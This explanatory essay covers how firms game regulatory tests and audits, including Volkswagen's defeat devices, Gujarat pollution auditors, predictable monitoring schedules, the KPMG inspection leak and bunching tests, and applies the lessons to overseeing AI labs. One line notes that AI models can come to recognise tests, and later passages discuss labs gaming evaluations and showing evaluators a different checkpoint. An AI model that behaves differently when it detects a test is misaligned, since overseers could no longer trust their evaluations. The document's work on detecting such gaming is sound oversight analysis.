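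In ordinary driving, this check quickly rules out a test. After ten minutes on a motorway at 110 km/h, a car has covered about 18 kilometres, more than the entire FTP-75 test covers in half an hour. The number of stored profiles grew from five in 2007 to ten in the latest versions. Some of the later profiles were so loose that one fitted ten tests and would also have fitted many real trips. For these profiles, the software also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer. If a driver turned it more than 20 degrees for over a second, the software ruled out those tests.

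### Three cars in California

Researchers in Europe had already found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit on certain test routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, wanted to know how diesels performed on American roads, where the limits were stricter. It hired a West Virginia University team, which had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by team member Thiruvengadam (2019).

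The team found few diesels to rent near home, so it went to Los Angeles, as WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) recounts. It rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5 from two agencies and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the work without naming the models. The team fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust as the car drives, and took it over five routes: a motorway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. It also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, to Seattle and back. CARB lent its certification laboratory for tests of the two Volkswagens.

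| Car | NOx control | In the laboratory (limit: 0.043 g/km) | On the five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Lean NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | SCR | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | SCR | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The design of the study ruled out most innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the team checked its portable instruments against CARB's laboratory equipment. The instruments and a passenger made the Jetta about 9 per cent heavier than in a certification test, too little to multiply its emissions by 15. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises NOx, while the road tests began with a warm engine, so emissions on the road should if anything have been lower. One route closely followed the Los Angeles streets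 on which regulators had based the original FTP cycle, and even there the Jetta exceeded the limit at least 15-fold. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could stay clean on most of the same roads.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. Their caution was justified, because a road test can show that a car emits more than its certificate suggests, but not why. A later ICCT analysis (2014) combined their results with data on European cars, covering 15 vehicles and 97 trips in total, and found that road emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Exceeding the limit was so common in Europe that high emissions alone did not indicate a defeat device.

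### From a discrepancy to an admission

CARB opened an inquiry in May 2014. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it offered to recall about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problems. Volkswagen later admitted to the Department of Justice that the update also used the steering wheel to make the cars better at detecting tests.

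In May 2015 CARB began testing an updated Passat. On the road, its NOx was somewhat lower but still far too high. CARB then took the car back to the dynamometer and repeatedly ran the middle phase of FTP-75, which occurs only once in the official procedure. The NOx rose as the test went on, although the catalyst was hot enough to work. This was an off-cycle test, meaning one run under conditions outside the official procedure to see whether good results persist. Unlike in the road tests, CARB could control everything else in the laboratory, so Volkswagen could not blame traffic, hills or weather.

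None of the company's explanations fitted these results. The EPA and CARB made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an adequate explanation. In August an employee disobeyed superiors and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September 2015 (CARB, 2015), and the EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September. The EPA's *Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' road emissions at up to 40 times the standard.

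The admission came nearly 16 months after the West Virginia report. The outsiders' measurements started the inquiry, and CARB's extra tests ruled out the excuses one by one, but Volkswagen kept denying the truth until it risked losing a year of sales by staying silent. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. One felony was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents, though the company recovered many of them and reported the destruction itself.

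### Finding the trick in the software

Testers of a finished car can only measure its exhaust under different conditions. Contag and colleagues instead examined the software in an engine computer that Bosch supplied to Volkswagen and other carmakers. They got copies of the software from a Volkswagen website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify their cars' engines. These enthusiasts also circulate Bosch's technical documents, which the researchers used to learn how the acoustic condition worked.

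They then wrote a program called CurveDiff to search for the same trick in other versions. Software that checks a trip against a test has to look up two curves, which give the greatest and least distance the car could have covered by that moment. CurveDiff looks for pairs of look-ups that take the same input, read different curves and feed into one comparison. It then checks whether a published test fits between the two curves. It ignores the last tenth of each test because some versions switched to road settings shortly before the end, when the extra NOx would barely have affected the result.

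The researchers collected 963 pieces of software, and CurveDiff analysed 924 of them, typically in less than two minutes each. It found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44 per cent. These are only potential defeat devices because a check that recognises a test is harmless if nothing depends on its result. In 333 of the 406, at least one test profile was switched on. In 247, the researchers confirmed that the check's result changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. Some of the 406 date from 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, but the old code may have remained in them with little effect. The researchers used whatever Volkswagen software they could find, so the 44 per cent figure is not an estimate for cars in general.

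CurveDiff is fast, but it finds only the kind of defeat device it was built to find. The Fiat 500X had a simpler one, which the researchers found by reading the documents and code. The car's software began to clear the NOx trap less often about 27 minutes after the engine started, and the European laboratory test at the time lasted less than 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels could not detect a laboratory test and had no function that ran the emissions controls only during one. Both claims may have been literally true, because the timer ran on every trip and did not check whether the car was being tested.

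Software analysis also works only if engineers wrote the trick as explicit instructions, and AI models do not come to recognise tests that way.

### Europe's argument over temperature

*Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) concludes that most if not all makers of diesel cars in the European Union used some type of defeat device. Few were as blatant as Volkswagen's. Typically the software turned down the emissions controls when the air was cold, when the engine was already warm at the start, or after a set time. The official test was short and began with a cold engine in a room at 20 to 30°C, so a car could pass without its software detecting the test.

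American and European law both let carmakers weaken emissions controls when necessary to protect the engine. In cold air, recirculated exhaust can leave deposits that clog valves, so some reduction may be reasonable, but how much was disputed. American regulators had issued many guidance letters and further rules to specify what was allowed. Bernard and colleagues write that European regulators had no such guidance and generally did not question what manufacturers told them.

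The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of defeat devices. In December 2020 it ruled that a carmaker cannot justify one by saying that it slows wear or clogging. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagen cars whose exhaust recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33°C, because of software installed in the update meant to remove Volkswagen's original cheat. The court held that this software was a defeat device. It could be legal only if it prevented an immediate risk of damage that would make driving dangerous, and not if the car would need it for most of the year.

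On 10 July 2026, the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën had fitted illegal devices (Vimal, 2026, *Carmakers win bulk of first UK High Court diesel emissions ruling*). The trial examined 20 sample cars, but the ruling also binds about 800,000 similar claims against other makers, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* (Teknisk Ukeblad). The judge, Sara Cockerill, found some breaches, and compensation for those is still undecided (Gulf News, *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*).

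In October the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). English courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after 2020, so the same engine software could be illegal in France but legal in England.

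The parties in these cases were arguing about whether the law allowed the cars to pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. Nobody needed to prove that they did, because it was common knowledge by then. Volkswagen's original software was an easier case, because its only purpose was to recognise the test, and the High Court had ruled in 2020 that it was a defeat device.

### Screening a car in seven steps

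A tester who can't read a car's software can still learn a good deal about it by changing the test conditions one at a time. Bernard and colleagues set out a procedure for this and tried it on two diesel Mercedes C-Class cars, a C180 and a C200. The tester measures the car's emissions under the official conditions, then outside them, then under them again, and compares the results.

| Under official conditions | Outside them | Back under official conditions | Likely explanation |
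|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Little reason for suspicion |
| Low | High | Low | Possible defeat device |
| Low | High | Still high | Strong suspicion of a defeat device |
| High | High | High | Probably a fault in the car |

The third pattern is the most suspicious because a physical effect should end when the conditions that caused it end. A catalyst that works badly in cold air, for example, should recover in warm air. If emissions stay high after the air warms, the software has probably classified the test as over.

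Step 1 is to choose a car, because a full investigation takes a lot of time. Step 2 is to confirm that the car works properly and that it emits more on the road than in the laboratory. The C200 passed the official laboratory test with 15 per cent to spare, but on the road it emitted 6.5 times the limit, and the C180 emitted 8.3 times the limit. A Volkswagen Passat emitted much less than the C180 on the same route, so the route did not explain the C180's high emissions.

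In step 3, the testers fit their instruments. A simple sensor at the exhaust pipe may be enough to show that emissions are high. Testers can also measure the gas before it reaches the catalyst. This takes more intrusive work, but it shows whether the engine is producing more NOx or the catalyst is removing less.

Step 4 takes place on roads and test tracks. The researchers drove the C200 four times over one route that met the rules of Europe's new road test, and measured emissions at 2.6 to 7.3 times the laboratory limit. The engine's output varied with the air temperature. They also drove the official laboratory cycle on a track to see whether the car behaved differently when it was really moving.

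Then they drove the same lap 14 times. From the third lap, the engine produced more NOx and the car used more urea to clean it up, as it should. From the tenth lap, the car used less urea, although the driving had not changed and the engine was still producing about as much NOx. There is no obvious physical reason for this, so the software was most likely limiting the urea according to time, distance or the amount already used.

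In Step 5, testers move to the laboratory, where they can vary one condition and hold the rest constant. They began with small changes meant to trip a simple test-detecting switch, and with others that should matter little, such as turning on the air conditioning. Later they cooled the room, started with a warm engine, or replaced the official speed profile with one for city driving. In the C180, NOx rose in colder air and after a warm start. The rise after a warm start is more telling, because emissions should normally be easier to control when the engine is warm.

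In step 6 the testers combine the results, and in step 7 they take them to the manufacturer, hear its explanation and design further tests to check it. CARB had done the same with Volkswagen. The procedure narrows the range of believable excuses, so the company has to give a specific technical reason that someone can test. It cannot prove intent, and Mercedes denies designing its systems to get around the tests. An outside group can carry out the first six steps on its own, but it cannot make a manufacturer answer in the seventh.

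### New tests and new duties

A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all carmakers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its normal testing (announcement republished by The Auto Channel, 2015). CARB sent a similar letter. The agencies would test in any conditions that a driver might reasonably encounter, without saying in advance which ones.

Even a few unannounced changes to the test make cheating risky. Suppose a defeat device can cope with only 12 of 20 plausible variations on the official test. If the regulator picks three of the 20 at random, the car has only a 19 per cent chance of passing all three. The carmaker could write software that covers more variations, but the car would then run cleanly on more real trips, and the carmaker would gain less from cheating.

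CARB ran its new screening tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger, 3-litre engines, and on 2 November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using a second defeat device in those engines. The company later admitted that the engines injected less urea on the road, so that it could fit a smaller tank and leave more room for luggage. Regulators took less than six weeks to catch the second device, compared with almost 16 months for the first, but this time they already knew that Volkswagen had cheated.

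Europe moved part of the official test out of the laboratory. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a "real driving emissions" test, in which a car fitted with portable instruments is driven for 90 to 120 minutes on town, country and motorway roads. Traffic and weather make every run different, so software can't compare the trip with a stored curve. At first, the road limit for NOx was 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

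Since 2016, carmakers in the EU have also had to declare any strategy that turns down the emissions controls outside the conditions of the road test. The United States already had a similar duty when Volkswagen was cheating. Each application for a certificate had to describe and justify every device that could change the emissions controls. Volkswagen's staff explained their technology to the regulators in detail but left out the software that cheated the test. A duty to declare does not stop a company from lying, but it makes an undeclared strategy an offence in itself. Regulators then don't have to prove that the strategy was unjustified, which took years in the European courts.

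Even with these measures, the manufacturer still prepares the car for its first approval and could prepare it specially, so regulators also test cars that customers are driving. An EU regulation that took effect in September 2020 requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before, and a fifth of these checks must concern emissions. A country with 2.8 million registrations has to make at least 70 checks, 14 of them on emissions. With so few checks, the choice of cars matters a great deal. The European Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Accredited independent laboratories can run tests that count officially.

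Roadside remote sensing helps regulators choose which models to investigate. A device shines infrared and ultraviolet light across the road and measures how much of it a passing car's exhaust plume absorbs, while a camera reads the number plate. The driver doesn't have to stop, and nothing alerts the car or its maker beforehand. One reading covers only about a second of driving and is very imprecise, but averaging many readings reduces the error. If a single reading is typically off by 500 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, an average over 400 cars of the same model is off by only about 25, which is precise enough to distinguish a model that meets the 80-milligram limit from one that emits 600. Remote sensing can't show why a model emits too much, so regulators still have to put a suspicious model through something like the seven steps.

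### Has the cheating stopped?

The EU's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre have monitored the new rules and found no evidence of a defeat device in use since 2020, according to the European Commission's *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023). The Commission was judging its own reform, and a clever device might escape the centre's tests. But the finding is still somewhat credible, because several groups with the right instruments were looking and any of them could get hold of the cars.

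The American record is less reassuring. In January 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty without admitting wrongdoing. The government alleged that it had put defeat devices on about 630,000 pickup engines from model years 2013 to 2019, and undisclosed control software on another 330,000 from 2019 to 2023. If the allegation is right, Cummins was still leaving software out of its declarations years after Volkswagen's guilty plea. In January 2025 Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, agreed to plead guilty to a scheme that involved giving regulators made-up test data for engines from 2010 to 2022, which required no special software.

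Punishment has also been slow. In May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen confessed, a German court convicted four of its former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two to prison. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the company has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States. Sums that large should deter a company that expects to be caught, but the engineers who write the software may reasonably expect to have left the company by then.

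Carmakers can also adapt to a new test without breaking any rule. The European road test must include at least 16 kilometres in town. Suppose a cold engine emits an extra gram of NOx before its catalyst warms up. That adds about 63 milligrams per kilometre over 16 kilometres, but 333 over a 3-kilometre school run. A manufacturer that tunes its engine to the test has little reason to spend money on cutting emissions from short trips. The test also has temperature and altitude limits. Outside those limits, a carmaker may still turn down the emissions controls if it declares the strategy and the authority accepts its reasons.

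In 2018 the European Commission found carmakers inflating their carbon dioxide emissions in a new laboratory test instead of understating them. The EU was about to set targets as percentage cuts from each company's test results, so a higher starting figure would make the later targets easier to meet. Some manufacturers tested cars with empty batteries or switched off the system that stops the engine at traffic lights, and some declared higher figures than they had measured. On average, the declared figures were about 4.5 per cent above the measured ones. EU scientists noticed the problem because they checked for suspiciously high figures as well as suspiciously low ones. The EU then based the targets on measured values.

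Euro 7, the next set of European standards, was due to apply to new car models from 29 November 2026. It requires cars to monitor their own emissions throughout their lives, which would give regulators a continuous record similar to the German central bank's register of securities. Carmakers will supply the sensors and software that keep this record, so regulators will still need roadside readings and road tests to check it.

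## What happens when audits are predictable, or paid for by the firm being audited?

Most regulators lack a monthly record of a firm's holdings or a finished product they can rent and test, so they send an inspector or accept a report from an auditor the firm has hired. But a firm can prepare if it knows when inspectors will come or what they will examine, and an auditor may depend on the firm for business. Researchers have measured how these problems distort audit results in several industries, usually by comparing the results with measurements the firm did not control.

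### Auditors who depend on the plant

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor can lose its licence for filing false reports.

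A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants kept the usual system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others, and a central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The least accurate quarter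 got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the usual system, where auditors had not been told to expect it. Those auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent were over it in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reforms cut such false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

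Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the usual system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of punishment, since it rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but ordered or threatened these penalties in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

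Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show which reform had the largest effect. There is weaker evidence that pay for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped just as it began. Backchecks probably helped too. Auditors who had recently had one became more accurate even at plants under the usual system, apparently because they now thought they could be checked there. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. If nobody checked the work, an auditor could pocket a higher fee without reporting accurately. An auditor who still depended on plants for future business would want a reputation for leniency even if the work were checked.

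An outside evaluator that an AI lab chooses and pays would face the same temptation. But better auditors don't help if a firm avoids being audited. Around 30 per cent of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, although the law required one, and the evidence suggests that under the usual system these included especially dirty plants. An AI lab can legally stay out of a voluntary framework.

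Random assignment can also fail if the audited party finds another way to pay the auditor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies Chinese cities and the firms assigned to run their air-monitoring stations. Some cities gave these firms other contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time of signing. Signing a contract with a monitoring firm would not obviously improve the air, so it is more likely that the firm did the city a favour. An evaluator that also sells consulting or software to a lab would have a similar conflict of interest, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

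### Monitored days and inspection weeks

In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. American counties have had a similar opportunity. The EPA requires them to keep airborne particles below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter rules and it may lose federal money for roads. Measuring particles takes a lot of manual work, so many monitors run only every sixth day. By a 1993 EPA estimate, sampling every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The agency publishes the sampling calendar before the year begins.

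In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in every six when air monitors were off. The satellite passes once a day and records how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was on average 1.6 per cent higher on days when the monitor was off. It was about the same on all five of those days and fell only on the monitored day.

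Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the only likely cause of the gap. Zou found no such gap around sites with daily monitors. He also tracked 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The gap closed at those sites, mainly because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored.

A gap of 1.6 per cent is small, but the gap was much larger when a county risked exceeding the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It was more than 7 per cent when the county's average for the previous month had been above that limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. If ground-level pollution follows the satellite's figures, a 7 per cent gap makes the monitor's average about 5.5 per cent too low. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms would then record 14.6 and appear to meet the limit.

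Many separate factories would find this hard to coordinate, and the pass or fail applies to the whole county. Zou therefore examined the public warnings in which local governments ask people to drive less and save energy on high-pollution days. Governments were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings are probably a small part of the explanation, but the pattern suggests that some officials planned around the monitoring schedule.

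The simplest remedy may be to measure more often. Where monitors ran every third day, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance, though Zou found signs of gaming at some of these sites too. A random schedule would make it harder to plan ahead, as random reference dates would for banks. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one costs more to administer.

Surprise inspections keep a firm from preparing for a particular day, but the firm can still behave better once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, now sends its inspectors unannounced for visits of several days. When it still gave notice, hospitals complied better with its standards as an inspection approached, and the improvement began to fade afterwards, according to a Joint Commission summary of research on data from 1995 to 1997.

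*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during an unannounced inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. The study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Medicare is the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65.

| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Inspection weeks | Other weeks | Difference after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
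|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | 0.12 points lower |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | 0.38 points lower |

Hospitals admitted about 245,000 patients in inspection weeks, so the overall difference amounts to roughly 290 fewer deaths. The margin of error is wide, and the true difference could be close to zero. But when Barnett and colleagues assigned hospitals random inspection dates 1,000 times, the real dates showed a larger fall in mortality than 99.5 per cent of the random ones. Mortality also returned to its earlier level when the inspectors left.

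It is unclear what the hospitals did differently. Patients were similar in both periods, and the researchers found no significant change in infections or several other measures of safety. They suspect staff were more attentive. Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* quotes Barnett comparing the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police officer.

Nobody was cheating here, and the patients presumably benefited, but an inspector who judges a hospital by its inspection week will think it slightly safer than it usually is. Barnett and colleagues could measure the difference only because Medicare also keeps records for weeks without inspections. An AI lab's staff may likewise respond to misuse more quickly during a government review, without any plan to deceive. To learn how well the lab normally responds, officials would need its logs from before and after the review.

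### KPMG and the confidential list

A firm can prepare for a surprise inspection if someone tells it what the inspectors will look at. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of accounting firms' audits of US-listed companies, and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. KPMG then made better inspection results a priority.

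In a 2019 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, KPMG admitted that in 2015 it had hired a PCAOB official named Brian Sweet, who brought with him the confidential list of that year's inspections and the criteria for choosing them (*In the Matter of KPMG LLP*). According to the settlement, his superiors at KPMG had him tell some audit partners why the PCAOB had selected their work, so that they could give inspectors better answers. They also had him help a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's selections. KPMG had already locked most of the audit files on the list, and nobody appears to have altered any that year.

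In March 2016 KPMG received a list early enough to make more use of it. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who now worked at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them, but professional rules gave auditors 45 days to assemble the final files. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes for the audit teams to make. To hide the reason, a partner told the teams that the reviews were part of routine work on all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

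KPMG had often been criticized for how it audited the money banks set aside for bad loans. In 2016 inspectors had no complaints about its work on general provisions of this kind, and they said two of the bank audits Sweet had reviewed were examples of high quality. Thomas Whittle, the KPMG partner responsible for inspections, worried that if the firm couldn't get the next list, it would have trouble explaining a return to poor results.

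After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements. Six had deficiencies in the same area. If each of the seven reviewed audits had started with a 60 per cent chance of such a deficiency, the chance of all seven passing would have been about 1 in 600. The two groups may have differed, and inspectors may have looked harder once they knew about the leak. But even if the rate was only 30 per cent, the chance of all seven passing would have been only 8 per cent. An overseer can set up the same comparison by keeping some tests in reserve. A lab that does much better on questions it might have seen than on new ones of the same difficulty has probably prepared for them.

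The inspectors had not noticed anything wrong. In early 2017 Wada passed on the next inspection list, which covered 47 audits, most or all of them still in progress. David Middendorf, who ran the national office, called the information "too good not to use". But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit would be inspected, she suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

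KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Staff shared answers, and some edited a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. KPMG now locks its electronic audit files within two business days of issuing a report. The PCAOB (2022) fined the firm's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

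A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, and Wada to nine months. Courts later threw out both convictions. In 2022 a federal appeals court had ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans is not "property" under the fraud law that prosecutors had used. *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* (Rollins, 2023) reports that the prosecutors conceded their evidence no longer met the standard. Courts also threw out the convictions of four people who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). One of them, Holder, had already served eight months.

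An official who passes a government's secret test questions to an AI lab might therefore not be committing wire fraud either. Other laws could still apply, especially if the questions were classified. The best protection is to replace the questions often, so that a leaked set is soon out of date.

### Readings just below a limit

Duflo and colleagues paid for second measurements, called backchecks, which let them prove that auditors' readings were false. But the auditors' figures looked odd even without the backchecks. Under the usual system, 73 per cent of their dust readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, compared with only 19 per cent in the backchecks. An auditor who makes up a reading will naturally choose one that passes without looking too good.

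Economists call this kind of pile-up bunching. To measure it, an analyst sorts the readings into narrow bands, uses the bands far from the limit to estimate how many readings should fall near it, and compares that estimate with the actual count. Suppose the limit is 150 and a regulator receives these reports.

| Reading | Number expected from the trend | Number reported |
|---|---|---|
| 120–130 | 20 | 20 |
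| 130–140 | 18 | 18 |
| 140–150 | 16 | 43 |
| 150–160 | 14 | 2 |
| 160–170 | 12 | 3 |
| 170–180 | 10 | 4 |
| 180–190 | 8 | 8 |

There are 27 more readings than expected just below the limit, and 27 fewer in the three bands above it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that averages 16 will rarely go above 28. The match between the excess and the shortfall suggests that auditors moved 27 readings from above the limit to just below it. In the real data from Gujarat, the two matched almost as closely. The share of dust readings just below the limit was 54 percentage points higher in the audits than in the backchecks, and the share above the limit was 52 points lower.

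The test does not show which 27 of the 43 readings are false. An official who accused all 43 plants would probably be wrong about 16 of them.

Checking for bunching just below a limit can also raise a false alarm when every reading is honest. A plant that spends just enough on filters to comply will end up close to the limit. Readings can also bunch if the regulator, under pressure from industry, has set the limit at a level that most plants already just meet. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations only because the backcheck readings did not bunch. An AI lab might honestly produce the same pattern by limiting a model's cyber training so that the model stays just below the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

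Bunching tests also need many results, and a handful of labs releasing a few frontier models a year won't provide enough. They might work on the hundreds of separate tests that one lab runs on a model, if those tests have pass marks. They won't catch a careful cheat who makes false results vary as much as real ones. A secret threshold would prevent some gaming, because a lab can't aim just below a threshold it doesn't know, but it would also make bunching less useful as a warning sign.

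Missing readings can be suspicious too. Local governments in the United States often run their own air monitors, and a monitor that is off can't record a violation. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors shut down more often when the same governments issued pollution alerts. These alerts rely on the governments' own forecasts, so they show when officials expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with suspicious timing in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing could have innocent causes, such as hot weather that both worsens pollution and breaks equipment. An overseer with access to a lab's records could similarly check whether test logs are missing more often for the models or dates that worried the lab's own staff.

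### Comparing reports with an independent measure

A second measurement that the firm can't influence is stronger evidence than a pattern in its own reports. In July 2014 China tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired power plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas in most regions, and to 50 in "key regions", which were especially polluted and populous. Sensors in the chimneys sent hourly readings to public websites, but the plants operated the sensors.

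*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these reports with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the study used only 35 relatively isolated plants, each with at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

| | New limit | Fall in the plants' own readings | Fall in the satellite's readings |
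|---|---|---|---|
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | 51% | About zero |
| Other regions | 200 mg/m³ | 32.5% | 20.8% |

As in the German bank study, the percentages are changes in logarithms, so the 51 per cent is actually about 40 per cent. Even if every plant reports honestly, the satellite data should show a smaller fall than the chimney sensors, because other sources of sulphur dioxide did not have to meet the new limits. That could explain the difference in the ordinary regions, but it does not easily explain why the satellite data show no fall in the key regions, where the plants accounted for about the same share of local capacity.

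The comparison suggests that some plants facing the toughest limit changed their readings instead of their emissions. It can't prove this, because the number of plants is small and emissions from other sources nearby may have risen. Plants in key regions also reported exceeding the new limit, with only about half of their hourly readings meeting it just after the deadline. Karplus and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of the data and how plants collect it. Satellites can help with only some of that work, because just 16 per cent of the 256 plants in the full dataset were isolated enough for this comparison.

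An overseer with test access can compare a lab's results with its own. Trends are more informative to compare than individual scores, because the overseer will often get less out of a model than the lab does. Suppose a lab reports that its old model succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at a break-in exercise and its new one in 20 per cent, while officials who tested both models in the same way got 15 and 16 per cent. The officials' weaker methods could explain their much lower score for the old model, but would not easily explain why they saw no improvement in safety. The lab may have an innocent explanation, for instance that it tested the new model with filters that the officials' version lacked, but the discrepancy would give the officials a reason to ask about such differences.

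## Is the model that was shown the model that is used?

In April 2026 the name Mythos Preview covered two versions of Anthropic's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first tested an early checkpoint. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and never completed a second simulation involving industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. This one completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

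Anthropic's partner companies got the stronger version on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use. The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests and found that the April version was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, while the early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some sceptics who thought Mythos Preview was nothing special had been looking at results for the early version.

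Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A lab still training a model in the weeks before launch can easily give testers a version that is soon out of date.

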